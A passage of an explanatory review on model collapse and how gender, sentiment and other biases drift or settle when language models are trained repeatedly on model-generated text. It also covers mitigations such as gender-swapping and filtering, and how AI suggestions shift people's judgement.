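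*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes "model collapse", a term it attributes to Shumailov and colleagues in 2023. When models repeatedly train on earlier models' output, their text can drift away from the human original and gradually lose rare content.

Suppose one folktale in 100 has a talking fish, and each new model learns from 100 tales written by the last one. Every model reproduces the proportions in its training text, so on average it isn't biased against talking fish. But there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the first 100 tales include none, and then no later model writes about one. After two rounds, the chance that talking fish have disappeared is about 53%. Content that appears in 30 tales out of 100 has practically no chance of being lost this way.

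Real models learn from far more text, so only much rarer content would vanish by chance alone. Rare content disappears faster if a model also favours likely continuations, as it does at a low temperature. This loss doesn't depend on whether the content is good or bad, so it could remove an unusual threat or an unusual piece of luck. It gives no reason to expect that something as common as bad news will take over.

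Now suppose that half of every training set consists of human tales. Even if one model has lost the fish, about 0.5% of the tales in the next training set will have one. If the models again reproduce what they learn, the share rises to 0.75%, then 0.875%, and approaches the original 1%. Proskurina and her co-authors cite several studies showing that enough human text can prevent or weaken collapse.

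Human text can't completely cancel a bias that every model adds. Suppose each model wrote about talking fish half as often as they appeared in its training text. If each model trained only on the previous model's output, talking fish would eventually disappear. If each trained on an equal mix of human text and the previous model's output, their share of the training text would settle at about 0.67%, a third below the human level of 1%.

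### Does the drift go in one direction?

Proskurina and colleagues tested whether training on model output strengthens gender bias. They first trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human biographies covering 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became the training text for the next round, and so on for five rounds. In half of the experiments, each round continued training the latest model. In the other half, the latest model only wrote the biographies, and each round of training started again from an earlier version.

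To measure bias, the researchers showed the model human biographies and had it choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. They combined the differences between its accuracy for women and for men into a score, where 0 means no gender gap. The model scored 13.2 after training on the human biographies.

| How the model wrote biographies | Model trained in each round | Highest score | Score after five rounds |
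|---|---|---|---|
| By continuing the openings of human biographies | The latest one | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| By continuing the openings of human biographies | An earlier version | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| From three human examples | The latest one | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| From three human examples | An earlier version | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The score rose in the first round of all four experiments, to at least 15.8, while the model's results on a general knowledge test hardly changed. This supports the researchers' argument that bias can grow before a model becomes noticeably worse in other ways. The model also increasingly followed familiar stereotypes, favouring women when identifying nurses and men when identifying professors.

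In the experiment that ended at 13.5, the model's knowledge score fell from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would achieve, and it became worse at identifying professions. The gender gap may therefore have shrunk because the model lost ability rather than because it became fairer.

Another bias test, which measured how often the model preferred a stereotyped sentence to a similar one without the stereotype, gave less consistent results. By the end, this preference was slightly weaker in the two experiments that used human openings and stronger in the other two. These mixed results and the model's small size make it hard to predict what a much larger model would do.

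Bias can also move towards a middle level. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, had Google's small Gemma 2 model write new instructions based on old ones for three rounds, without retraining it. They started with sets of instructions with low, medium or high gender bias. By one measure, the share of clearly gendered instructions rose from 8% to 11% in the low-bias set, but fell from 18% to 13% in the medium-bias set and from 27% to 20% in the high-bias set.

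This looks like an attractor, as in the long chains of retellings, but three rounds were too few to show whether the sets would have converged. A second measure, a count of stereotyped pairings of pronouns and jobs, rose by 24% in the medium set, so even the direction of change depended on the measure.

*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) varied the properties of the initial human text and found that they affected whether a model's initial political bias grew or shrank under repeated training. Text from one internet domain also had little influence on what the model generated for another. The crime news and holiday reviews a model generates might therefore drift in different directions, even if it is trained on both.

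Across the web, AI text tends to be more cheerful than other text. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classed about 35% of new websites in mid-2025 as AI-written or AI-assisted. These sites had an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for other sites, and their texts were 33% more similar to one another in meaning.

The comparison doesn't show that AI made any particular text more cheerful, because people may use AI more for advertisements than for complaints. Either way, later models trained on these pages will learn from more positive text, which could make their tone more positive without changing which facts they include.

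### The loop nobody has closed

None of these experiments followed a preference for negative, threatening or counterintuitive content from people to a model, back to people and into a second model. The face experiment followed a negative bias in judgement from people to a model and then to a second group of people. The work on student writing and on repeated training examined gender bias, and tested its effects on people and on later models separately.

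Researchers could test whether biases pass from a model to people and then to a later model. They would train a model on people's retellings, have other people read its summaries, and then ask those readers to retell stories the model had never seen. A second model would learn from these new retellings. A parallel chain without models would show how much people change the stories by themselves. Coders would need to count good events, bad events, threats and impossible details separately from tone.

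The outcome is hard to predict because a bias could grow at one step of the loop and shrink at the next. ChatGPT kept more of the bad events in a story, but newer models often soften the wording, and people add material of their own.

### What reduces the bias?

In the student experiment, 39% of the recommended jobs matched the graduate's gender stereotype when the model was told to avoid stereotypes, compared with 71% when it was told to use them. The figure for students without AI was 45%, which wasn't significantly different from the 39%. Students whose model was told to avoid stereotypes treated women and men more alike partly by recommending typically male jobs to both, in 62% of the plans for men and 60% of those for women.

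Instructions to make only limited edits are less reliable. The models that edited student essays changed the meaning even when the prompt asked for minimal edits. With expert comments on the essay, the models still changed its emotional wording, but by less.

Kattamuri and colleagues tried to make generated data fairer by adding a gender-swapped version of each gendered prompt, such as "male nurse" for "female nurse". They trained a simple classifier on the instructions and measured how unequal its predictions were for the two genders. Swapping cut this inequality by 91% on average, from 0.207 to 0.018. Adding the same number of neutral instructions didn't help, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data.

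That reduction may overstate how much the bias fell. Without any countermeasure, the classifier's score was highest for the set that began with the least bias (0.424) and lowest for the one that began with the most (0.057). The score may therefore mainly reflect whether the data contain equal amounts of text about women and men, which swapping almost guarantees. Kattamuri and colleagues didn't train a new language model on the balanced data, so it is unclear whether such a model would write fewer stereotypes.

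Filtering worked less well. Removing the most stereotyped instructions lowered the score from 0.424 to 0.241 for the low-bias set, but raised it from 0.140 to 0.278 for the medium-bias set and made no difference for the third. The researchers suggest that filtering also removes useful data and variety.

A more accurate model can improve people's judgement. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 when they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high pushed their estimates up by 2 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally strong. People may therefore be poor at noticing which systems are misleading them.

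Leaving the final text to a person reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. The career plans that students wrote with the biased assistant had a 24-point gap in agency, compared with 34 points in the model's own plans. Using a model only for information or advice seems safer, judging by the essays about money and happiness, but none of these experiments assigned people to light or heavy use.

People may also have little reason to limit their use of AI. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who either took suggestions from an AI or let it do most of the work. They assumed that the second approach improves each person's results more but leaves less variety for others to build on. The second approach spread through the population, even though groups that only took suggestions did better after about 18 generations.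 Taking suggestions could win only when people learned mainly from their own group, which allowed the habits of successful groups to spread.
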